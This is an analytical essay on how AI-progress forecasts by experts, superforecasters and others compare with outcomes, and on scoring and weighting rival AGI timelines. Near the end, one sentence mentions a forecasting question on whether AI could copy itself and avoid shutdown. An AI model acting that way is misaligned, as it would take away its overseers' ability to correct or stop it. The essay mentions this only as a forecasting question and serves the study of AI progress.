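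Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. Only 0.18 standard deviations separated the most accurate group of participants from the least accurate, a gap that luck could easily produce. The questions about climate technology are part of the reason. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the experts' median forecast was $3.50 and the superforecasters' was $4.50. Experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

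The experts in each field expected their own technology to advance faster than the superforecasters expected. This helped them on AI but hurt them on climate, so the AI result may reflect optimism about their own field as much as knowledge of it.

Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. The median of all the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts. There is weak evidence that it did slightly better than the no-change algorithm, but it did not beat the trend algorithm.

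The institute graded its own tournament. Its chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, whose research made superforecasters famous, so its finding that they did badly on AI is more believable than a favorable one would have been.

An earlier contest had a similar result. Sarma and colleagues describe how the researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI benchmarks from 2021 to 2023. AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on tests such as MATH, and the actual scores fell in the far upper tail of their forecast distributions. The two contests are not fully independent evidence, because both included MATH.

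### A survey about 2025

According to AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025), 421 people answered a survey between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025 about where AI would stand at the end of 2025. AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, recruited most of them through its newsletter and social media. The research group Epoch AI wrote up the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, and published them.

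| Question | Value given in the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (professional hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (extremely hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
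| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecast was very close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, but some of that accuracy was luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. The median of the forecasts made before the announcement was around 30% below the eventual result, and the median of those made afterwards was around 10% above it. The overall median of 40% was nearly perfect because it combined forecasts that were too low with forecasts that were too high.

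Epoch AI also described the OSWorld forecast as fairly close, based on a best recorded score of 66.3% at the time. A later correction raised that score to 72.6%, which makes the forecast more than 12 points too low.

Forecasters underestimated annualized revenue, the current rate of sales extended over a full year, by almost half. On a logarithmic scale, about half of the miss came from an outdated starting figure. The survey used $4.7 billion, which relied on an OpenAI number from August 2024, but Epoch AI puts the true figure at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow 3.4 times, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point. The other half of the miss came from revenue growing about 4.8 times in a year, faster than almost anyone expected.

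Forecasters also estimated whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts of an increase were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than saying 50% each time, but three questions are too few to show much. OpenAI decided the outcomes, and a fourth question, on persuasion, could not be resolved because OpenAI dropped that category.

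Some respondents also gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Across the seven questions in the table, 77% of these ranges contained it. The figure was 87% for SWE-bench Verified and 58% for revenue. Fewer than half of those who answered each question gave a usable range, and they may have been the more careful forecasters.

Before making their forecasts, respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. On the five benchmark questions, where higher scores are better, those who expected such machines by 2030 averaged −0.014 and those who expected them later averaged 0.059. This gap (p = 0.39) is tiny compared with the range of individual scores, which ran from about −6 to 2.

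That p-value doesn't show that the two groups are equally good forecasters. The test treats the respondents as the sample, but they all answered the same five questions, and a different year could have favored either group. The groups also had fairly similar views. Half the respondents expected these machines by 2030 and 90% by 2040, so the survey included few real skeptics.

People can also agree on benchmark scores but disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who helped write the *AI 2027* scenario, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that human-level AI is decades away. Much of their disagreement is over whether benchmark progress brings such AI much closer, which a contest to predict next year's scores can't settle.

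### Forecasts for the end of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public that began in 2025. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a panel member who writes about AI timelines, graded the panel's forecasts and his own against events up to October 2026.

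| Measure | Forecasts for the end of 2026 | Reached so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard programming problems | Median expert: 14%; Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Median expert: 3.4 hours; median superforecaster: 3.5; Todd: 6 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

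An AI system's time horizon is the length of the longest software tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long human experts would need. The panel's time horizon forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). When the survey opened on April 20, the record time horizon was 1.5 hours. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes, which was already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year.

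Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, that AI experts did better but were still too slow, and that the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. He attributes many of his own errors to uncertainty about whether a faster trend that began in 2024 would last. His forecasts often lay halfway between the faster trend and the old one, which can be a sensible average but will be wrong whichever trend continues.

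Todd's comparison exaggerates how one-sided the errors were, because he made it before the deadline. A forecast that a score will be 32% by December 2026 can be proved too low at any time, but it can't be proved too high until December. Similarly, in October Todd could say only that his own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies was possibly too optimistic. The AI Digest survey was graded after its deadline, and its forecasts were too high in some cases and too low in others. Even so, the 32% forecast was far too low, since the score has already reached 94%.

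Small benchmarks also make some misses look larger than they are. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the median expert expected a score of 33% on the hard LiveCodeBench Pro problems by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems in total. The experts' forecast of 14% for 2026 was about two problems.

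### A Millennium Prize Problem, 28 years early

The largest miss was in mathematics. Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 people who had published at leading AI conferences, the median date for AI solving an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem was about 2054. The Millennium Prize Problems are famous mathematical questions with $1 million prizes. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by its AI agents, to the one about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Todd had given a 7% chance of such a result by December 2027.

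Others had expected it sooner than the researchers did, but not in 2026. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. That forecast came from 277 experts, who answered in August and September 2025 according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025).

A median date alone doesn't show how surprised a forecaster should be when the event comes early, because that depends on how much probability they gave to the first few years. If the chance of a solution was the same every year, a median of 2054 implies about a 4% chance of one by September 2026, and the LEAP panel's 60% by 2040 implies about a 6% chance in the year after the survey. On this assumption, both groups treated what happened as very unlikely, though their dates look far apart.

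The 2054 figure also depends partly on how analysts combined the survey answers. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* how analysts processed earlier rounds of the same survey. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability for a milestone. The analysts fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and then combined the curves. The combined median date therefore depends partly on which curve they chose, and it may not be a date that any respondent gave.

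The survey covered many milestones, but people tend to discuss the one that arrived 28 years early. Picking out that miss afterwards is the reverse of picking out a forecaster's winning bets, and it may make the researchers look worse than a grade on every milestone would.

Whether a forecast counts as wrong can also depend on the question's wording. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) asks when an AI system working independently will solve one and have the proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. Its 17 forecasters had a median date of December 2035 and gave a 26.5% chance of this happening before 2030. A result that counts immediately for the LEAP panel doesn't count on Metaculus until a journal publishes it.

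### Misses and delays

Todd's favorable view of company leaders depends on how he graded them. He writes that when they predicted something would happen within six months, a reader who assumed it would take six to eighteen months would have done quite well.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades more strictly. The anonymous website picks prominent public predictions and marks each as a hit or a miss at its deadline. By September 4, 2026, it had settled five of eleven, and the only hit was the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. The misses included predictions by Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei that AI would write 90% of code, by OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and by Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

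The website grades a prediction that comes true a month late the same as one that never comes true. Todd's method separates them, but it works only for events that eventually happen. For example, the website lists as a miss the prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021, while a grader who measures delay has to keep that prediction open indefinitely.

Delays also matter more for longer-range predictions. If events take up to three times as long as company leaders predict, one expected in six months might take eighteen, which hardly affects most plans, but one expected in four years might take twelve. We don't know that delays grow in proportion to the length of the forecast, because Todd's rule covers only short-range predictions.

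Question selection biases both methods. The website picks the most prominent predictions, which are probably bolder than average, so its 20% hit rate is weak evidence about the accuracy of less prominent forecasts.

### A scenario, a mode and a median

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, two of its writers, graded its predictions for 2025 and put the overall pace of progress at about 65% of the scenario's. A preliminary update in July put it at about 75%. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70% to 90% in August.

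The figure depends on how Lifland and Kokotajlo combined the measures. Averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, but treating every prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They preferred the lower figures. The choice matters because they used the result to forecast. In the scenario, the takeover of AI research lasts from about 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would last from about 32 to 51 months after publication, or late 2027 to mid-2029. At 84%, it would last from about May 2027 to mid-2028. They then moved their estimate later, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, because they expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly.

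The scenario's accuracy varied widely across individual measures. It predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion at least four months later than predicted. Progress on METR's time horizon was 1.04 times as fast as in the model's central path, but 0.66 times as fast as in an erroneous graph published with the scenario.

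How good a forecast the scenario was also depends on whether it was meant to show the most likely year for an event or the median year. Suppose someone gives an event a 20% chance of happening in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, and spreads the other 47% thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but this person should still expect the event not to happen then, because they give it an 80% chance of happening later. The median, the year by which the event is as likely as not to have happened, is 2030.

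Forecasts of AI milestones often have a long tail of late dates, because the event can't come before now but could come decades later. In August 2026, Lifland's median date for a fully automated coder was January 2030. He gave it a 10% chance of arriving before June 2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after October 2070. Todd notes that *AI 2027* described the date its writers thought most likely (their mode), which was earlier than their median. When they graded it in February, Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

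A mode of 2027 and a median of 2030 can both have been reasonable even if 2027 passes without the event. A grader can check medians over many unrelated questions, since about half of the events should come before their median dates. To check modes, the grader also needs the probability given to each one, because a most likely year with a 20% chance should be right only one time in five.

A scenario is harder still to grade because it joins many details. If it has twenty independent details, each with a 90% chance, the chance that all come true is only 12%. Measuring real progress as a percentage of the scenario's pace avoids marking the whole scenario as false over one detail. But then the scenario can't fail outright, since slower progress only lowers the percentage. Without a probability for the scenario, nobody can give it a Brier score or a log score.

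### When forecasters grade themselves

The AI Futures Project's probability forecasts had the opposite problem from its scenario. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model, which used Kokotajlo's assumptions, had given less than a 4% chance that the factor would be that high by November.

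By the same measure, reality was now about five months ahead of *AI 2027*, although their August review had found progress slower than in the scenario. Both can be true because the review averaged progress since April 2025, while METR's estimate described the current speed.

The 1.7 is an estimate, so this miss is less certain than a missed benchmark score. METR wouldn't have been surprised by any overall speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times. If the true figure was 1.3, AI's share of it was even smaller, and the model's error was much smaller too.

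Forecasters who grade themselves may be tempted to choose flattering measures, so an admission of error is usually more believable than a claim of success. But this admission also supported the group's main message, because Lifland and colleagues concluded that the most advanced AI was coming sooner than they had thought and called for an urgent pause or slowdown. Forecasters who want to warn people lose little by admitting that their predictions were too cautious.

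Todd's self-grading raises the same concern. He had argued in early 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and nearly all the errors he found were forecasts that progress would be slower than it was. But he also published the 7% chance he had given to a Millennium problem being solved, which does not count in his favor.

Forecasters who grade themselves also choose the baselines. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that the boost AI gives to software research was behind the scenario's pace, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how large that boost was in early 2025. Outsiders can't check this measure as easily as a revenue figure. But Lifland and Kokotajlo published a spreadsheet showing how they resolved every quantitative prediction, so critics can combine the items differently.

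LEAP forecasters will also judge the outcomes of some of the questions they forecast. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, panelists estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The median expert gave 80%, with a median date of 2050 if it happens. Together, these figures imply about a 40% chance by 2050 and a 50% chance by roughly 2057. Quoting the 2050 date without the condition makes the experts sound more confident than they were.

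Forecasts of a vote can also be easy to misread. *Introducing LEAP* at first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. Panelists had instead predicted what share of their own panel would choose "rapid" in 2030, and the organizers changed the wording after a reader objected. Someone who is sure that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" can be nearly certain that most of it won't.

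### Forecasting no change

Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on political and economic questions with short deadlines, where the safest forecast is often that little will happen. Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, argues that predicting little change works until something large happens. If the world has a 2% chance of a pandemic each year, one will come every 50 years on average. Until then, people who said about 0% will have a better record than people who said 2%.

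Suppose one forecaster gives a 2% chance of a pandemic every year and another gives 0.1%. After 49 years without a pandemic, the likelihood ratio favors the second by 2.6 to 1. If a pandemic comes in the 50th year, the ratio favors the first by 7.8 to 1. If the true chance is 2% a year, a 20-year record would contain no pandemic about two-thirds of the time (0.98²⁰ ≈ 67%).

Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament fit Sempere's argument. The no-change algorithm did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. On the AI questions, forecasts of slow change did badly.

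AI forecasters can be tested in far less than 50 years, though, because benchmark scores, revenue and the pace of progress move within months. Anyone who forecasts no change in them will quickly fall behind. This answers part of Sempere's objection and suggests the right baseline for AI questions is the current trend, not the current level.

But trends also break. Respondents to the AI Digest survey who assumed that revenue would keep growing two to three times a year were well short of the actual 4.8 times. Todd did not predict the faster progress that began in 2024, and the AI Futures Project's model did not predict the speed-up in 2026. A forecaster who extends a trend has the same weakness as one who predicts no change, because the record looks good until the trend changes.

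These measures may also be poor guides to the milestones people care about, so a forecaster could be right about every benchmark and still be wrong about what they lead to. Epoch AI notes that RE-Bench was designed to track AI research, but its tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, unlike work on millions of lines of code. Sempere adds that the milestones are vague, and that a colleague knows of at least five definitions of "human-level AGI".

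### From short-run accuracy to long-run forecasts

The organizers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament hoped to learn whose long-run forecasts to trust by seeing who did well on the short-run questions. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

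That result compares people's short-run accuracy with their beliefs about 2100, because nobody knows yet which of those beliefs are accurate. It therefore doesn't show that short-run skill is useless at long range. Even a strong correlation would have shown only that good short-run forecasters tended to agree with one another about 2100.

The test was also weak. With 169 people, chance alone can easily produce a correlation of up to 0.15 in either direction. Noise in the accuracy scores also shrinks any real correlation. If only 15% of the variation in scores on 38 questions reflects lasting skill, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and belief would appear as 0.3 × √0.15, or about 0.12, which is too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size.

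Evidence from other subjects is thin. Sempere quotes Tetlock as saying in 2015 that there was no evidence anyone could predict geopolitics or economics ten years ahead beyond the obvious, and that experts' accuracy had fallen towards chance after five years. A 2023 study of slow-moving political variables found that experts forecasting 25 years ahead had a Brier score of 0.07. That score alone doesn't show skill, because if about 8% of the events happened, someone who forecast 8% every time would score about the same.

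Sempere also points out that good short-run forecasters disagree about AI, so choosing a panel for its members' records doesn't settle which timeline to believe. His own forecasting group, Samotsvety, expected AI to transform the world sooner than the institute's superforecasters did.

Some superforecasters have since changed their minds. The 2026 LEAP survey repeated a 2025 question about how important AI will be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where 8 is comparable to electricity. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters now expect faster progress on time horizons than the experts do. Their median date for AI completing eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts.

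A better test would score the same people's forecasts over several time horizons. Sarma and colleagues recommend frequent tournaments on AI milestones six months to two years away, which would provide the short-term scores. LEAP can do some of this because its members answer the same questions for 2026, 2030 and 2040, and the institute plans to look at what the most accurate members believe about other topics.

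The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.

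## Scoring and weighting rival AI timelines

Each year that passes without AGI slightly lowers the score of a forecaster who expected it soon, relative to forecasters who expected it later. If the forecaster gave a full probability distribution over arrival dates, a grader can measure this loss from the probabilities assigned to the years that have passed, without waiting for a deadline as a Yes/No question would require.

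### Scoring a date before the event happens

Suppose Gail thinks a milestone has a 30% chance of arriving in any year that starts without it, and Hugo thinks the chance is 5%.

| What has happened | Probability Gail gave it | Probability Hugo gave it | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quiet year | 0.70 | 0.95 | 1.36 to 1 for Hugo |
| Two quiet years | 0.49 | 0.90 | 1.84 to 1 for Hugo |
| Two quiet years, then arrival in the third | 0.147 | 0.045 | 3.3 to 1 for Gail |

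Each quiet year favors Hugo by 1.36 to 1, and the milestone's arrival favors Gail by 6 to 1. Hugo therefore stays ahead after the arrival only if at least six quiet years came first.

*Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (Taggart, Loveday and Louis, 2026) sets out the general rule. The grader picks a cut-off date. If the event has happened by then, the forecaster's log score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to the date it happened. Otherwise, it is the logarithm of the probability they gave to the event not happening by the cut-off. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating their real beliefs about every date up to the cut-off. For later dates, only the total probability affects the score.

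Scoring only the events that have happened would bring back the bias from grading questions early. Taggart and colleagues simulated 10,000 products that fail at random times and checked them after four months, when about 21% had failed. On those failures, a forecaster who always expected products to fail too soon got the best average score, beating one who used the same information correctly. Scoring AI timelines only on milestones already reached would likewise favor whoever expected everything early.

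The Brier score also has a version for dates, the continuous ranked probability score. For each date up to the cut-off, the grader computes the Brier score of the forecaster's probability that the event has happened by then, and adds up the results. With yearly dates, Gail's total is 0.35 after two years without the milestone, and Hugo's is 0.01. If the milestone arrives in the third year, the totals become 0.47 for Gail and 0.75 for Hugo, so Gail takes the lead on this measure too.

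The choice of cut-off can reverse a ranking. One simulated forecaster knew a lot about each product but always expected products to last too long. Another was unbiased but knew less. The first did better with a six-month cut-off, and the second did better with a twelve-month one. A ranking of AI forecasters made in 2030 could change in the same way by 2040, even if nobody's skill changes.

Many people state only a median date. Taggart and colleagues show that a grader can score medians before every event has happened, but that no sound method exists for scoring average dates that early. The grader replaces any date after the cut-off with the cut-off itself. If the cut-off is the end of 2030 and the event hasn't happened by then, a median of 2028 is two years off, while medians of 2040 and 2060 both get a perfect score.

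Timelines published in different years will have run for different lengths of time when someone grades them. According to *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026), the log score keeps the same form in that case, but the paper's version of the ranked probability score also needs an estimate of how likely the grader was to still be watching at each later date.

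### Three rivals after three years

*AI Timelines*, a November 2023 dialogue published by Habryka, gives three forecasters' median estimates of how long it would take for AI to be able to do 99% of the jobs that people could then do fully remotely. Daniel Kokotajlo's median was 4 years, Ajeya Cotra's was 13 and Ege Erdil's was 40. If we assume that each forecaster expected a constant annual chance of reaching the milestone, they gave probabilities of 59%, 85% and 95% to its not arriving within three years. It hasn't arrived, so the likelihood ratio favors Erdil over Kokotajlo by 1.6 to 1. Someone who initially weighted the three forecasts equally should now reduce the weight on Kokotajlo's from 33% to about 25%.

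That is a small change for three years, and it leaves out everything else that happened. In an Epoch AI podcast, Erdil recalled also guessing in the dialogue that the leading AI companies might have revenue of $30 billion or $100 billion a year in ten years. OpenAI and Anthropic passed $100 billion in annualized revenue within three years. He was also too pessimistic about mathematics. We can't turn these misses into a likelihood ratio, because neither he nor his rivals gave probabilities for them.

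Erdil and Kokotajlo have since given forecasts that can be scored. According to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gives around a 20% chance, and Kokotajlo more than 50%, that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. If it happens, the likelihood ratio favors Kokotajlo by at least 2.5 to 1. If it doesn't, the ratio favors Erdil by at least 1.6 to 1. So after the most dramatic question in their debate has resolved, someone who trusts them equally now will still give the loser a weight of up to 29% if the explosion happens, or up to 38% if it doesn't.

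### Whether an event happens and when

A date forecast combines a claim about whether something will happen with a claim about when. *Whether Is Not When* separates the two using deadline ladders, which are sets of Polymarket contracts on the same event with different deadlines. A week before the US struck Iran on February 28, 2026, contracts for a strike by February 28, March 31 and December 31 cost 20, 63 and 75 cents respectively. These prices implied a 75% chance of a strike by the end of the year and, if one came by then, a 27% chance (0.20/0.75) that it would come by February 28.

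The market's probability for what happened was 0.75 × 0.27 = 0.20, the probability of a strike times the probability of its date given a strike. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the log score splits exactly into a part for whether the strike came and a part for when. In base 2, these are −0.42 and −1.91. Traders were roughly right that a strike would come, and more than four-fifths of the penalty was for its date.

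The same split applies to Gail and Hugo if we treat their first three years as a ladder. Gail gave a 66% chance of arrival within three years and Hugo gave 14%, so the ratio on whether it would happen favors Gail by 4.6 to 1. Given arrival in those years, Gail put 22% on the third year and Hugo put 32%, because Gail expected an earlier date, so the ratio on timing favors Hugo by 1.4 to 1. Dividing 4.6 by 1.4 gives the overall ratio of 3.3 to 1 in Gail's favor.

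Across 282 ladders about geopolitical conflicts, prices were much more informative about whether an event would happen than about when. The study measures information in bits, where one bit means doubling the probability given to what happened. Prices added 0.25 bits a day to the base rate for whether an event would happen, and 0.04 bits to a forecast of the date that gave each remaining day the same chance. About one eighth of the information in prices therefore concerned timing, though the interval for the timing gain includes zero. Nearly all of that gain came from days when market prices already implied that the event was more likely than not.

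Traders still bet heavily on dates, with $836 million in profits and losses from timing, against $662 million from whether the events would happen. Only an estimated 1.4% to 3.8% of the 13,241 accounts tested had real timing skill, and the top 1% of the accounts with timing gains took 80% of those gains. Some of the skill lasted. Of the accounts that passed the test on the earlier half of the ladders, 22.5% passed again on the later half, compared with 9.0% of other accounts. But the skilled accounts' recent trades didn't improve predictions of whether an event would happen within three days.

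Timing matters even more in the argument about AI, where the two sides mostly agree that AI will eventually outperform humans at most work. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the median worried participant gave 88%. Forecasters who agree on that can still disagree by decades about the date, and Polymarket's traders were bad at predicting dates. The comparison is loose, because governments plan military strikes in secret, while AI progress shows up in public test scores and revenue.

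### Weighting the groups in the 2022 tournament

A grader with two rival forecasts of AGI can use the forecasters' earlier records to decide how much weight each forecast deserves. The grader first lists the questions on which the forecasters differed, before seeing the answers. For each question that resolves, the grader divides the probability one forecaster gave to the actual outcome by the probability the other gave it, then multiplies these ratios. The grader discounts the product for correlation between the questions, shrinks it towards 1 to 1, and uses the result to weight the two AGI forecasts in an average.

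The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament supplies four AI outcomes to try this on.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio for the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| All four, if independent | | | 65 |

Multiplying the ratios assumes the four questions were independent, which they weren't. With a correlation of ρ = 0.5, they count as 4/2.5 = 1.6 independent questions. The experts' typical ratio per question is the fourth root of 65, or about 2.8, so the evidence favors them by about 2.8^1.6, or roughly 5 to 1.

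This discount is approximate, because an exact ratio would require the probability each group gave to all four outcomes happening together, which nobody asked them for. The ratio also depends on the choice of ρ. If the questions were perfectly correlated, they would count as one, and the ratio would be 2.8 to 1.

Shrinking the ratio of weights toward 1 to 1 allows for the possibility that skill at forecasting test scores may not fully carry over to forecasting AGI. We have no data on how much carries over. If half the logarithm of the ratio carries over, 5 to 1 becomes about 2.2 to 1.

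We can now pool the two groups' forecasts on the tournament's question about AGI by 2030, which were 9% for the experts and 1% for the superforecasters.

| Weighting | Experts' weight | Pooled probability |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 50% | 5.0% |
| Discounted for correlation, then shrunk by half | 70% | 6.6% |
| Discounted for correlation | 84% | 7.7% |
| Undiscounted | 98% | 8.9% |

Perfect correlation without shrinking would give 6.9%, so a large disagreement about ρ changes the answer by only about two percentage points. The averaging method matters about as much, since averaging the log odds with equal weights gives 3.1% instead of 5.0%. Averaging the probabilities suits likelihood weights better, because those weights measure how likely each group's view is to be right.

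No set of weights can take the pool above 9%, although the four outcomes surprised both groups. Someone who expected progress as slow as the experts did, and then watched AI win an Olympiad gold medal, should raise their own forecast of AGI as well as their trust in the experts. Reweighting changes only the trust, so 7.7% is a better-weighted summary of what people believed in 2022, but not a good estimate for today.

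### The four questions are a selection too

Picking the AI questions after seeing the results introduces selection bias. Over all 38 resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, which would justify giving them nearly equal weight.

If the superforecasters' probabilities were right, Ville's inequality gives the experts at most a one-in-five chance of ever leading by 5 to 1 on a given set of questions. The Forecasting Research Institute lists six kinds of resolved question, on bioweapons, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons, AI benchmarks and other AI progress indicators. If a grader searches all six for the one that most favors the experts, the limit rises to six in five, which is above 100% and so rules out nothing. Even the undiscounted lead of 65 to 1 would have a limit of 9% after the same search.

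Someone who decided in 2022 to judge AI forecasters by AI questions doesn't need this correction, but would also have had to count the other indicators of AI progress, whichever group those indicators favored. The grader should therefore list the questions early and leave none out later. Including questions on which the rivals agreed does no harm, since the ratio for those questions is 1.

### Choosing questions that separate rivals

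Many AI questions resolve every year, but most say little about whose timeline is better. Suppose one forecaster gives an event 60% and a rival gives it 55%. If the first is right, the average gain in log score from asking the question is

0.6 ln(0.60/0.55) + 0.4 ln(0.40/0.45) ≈ 0.005.

If the rival gives it 20%, the gain is 0.38, or 75 times as much. Reaching a ratio of 20 to 1 would take about eight independent questions of the second kind and nearly 600 of the first.

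Benchmarks often produce questions of the first kind. For example, Epoch AI traced the disagreement between Lifland and Erdil largely to what the scores mean. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* describes the same divide between Lifland and Kokotajlo's side and people who see AI as a normal technology. Both sides accept that high scores don't translate directly into usefulness at work, but they disagree about how large the gap is. The normal technology side expects that for at least 50 years there will be many jobs in which people outperform the best AI.

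Benchmarks also stop measuring well when AI systems solve nearly all of the tasks. In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the best model's time horizon at a 50% success rate would be 24 hours by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by early March, METR had estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Forecasts of 8 hours and 40 hours would both fall inside that interval.

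Even precise time horizons might not do much to settle disagreements about AI timelines. Lifland and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that it is unclear what time horizon would correspond to a fully automated coder, or whether any finite one would. People also disagree about whether the trend will steepen. Lifland and colleagues therefore added two other measures to their model, revenue and how much AI speeds up the work of engineers at AI companies.

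Revenue is a promising test because both sides accept it. Erdil said on Epoch AI's podcast that faster revenue growth was probably the most informative development for him, and that progress in mathematics seemed basically irrelevant. He thinks most of AI's economic value will come from ordinary abilities such as carrying out a plan and adapting when circumstances change. The evidence so far favors the short-timelines side. *AI 2027* projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, and Anthropic was earning around $65 billion, according to Todd. For a fair contest, both sides would need to publish probabilities for revenue several years ahead and for how well AI handles long practical tasks.

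Erdil's predictions for 2027 would not favor his forecast over Kokotajlo's, even if they came true. He expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year, and presumably it could play video games. If Erdil's predictions come true and superintelligence doesn't arrive, only the absence of superintelligence would count in his favor.

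Questions that clearly separate rival views are hard to find. Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's project spent eight weeks searching for questions, mostly resolving by 2030, that would change their minds about the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. They expected even one of the best, whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown, to close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI capability were weak tests. The questions that mattered most to one side tended to matter less to the other. The project was about catastrophic risk, so revenue may be a better test of timelines than it was there.

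### One forecaster, a weighted pool or equal weights

Deferring to whoever has the best record is the simplest approach, but also the riskiest. If Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030, someone who adopted the superforecasters' 1% will have given that outcome a ninth of the probability that the experts did. If he doesn't, someone who adopted the experts' 9% will lose much less, because the experts gave that outcome 91% and the superforecasters gave it 99%.

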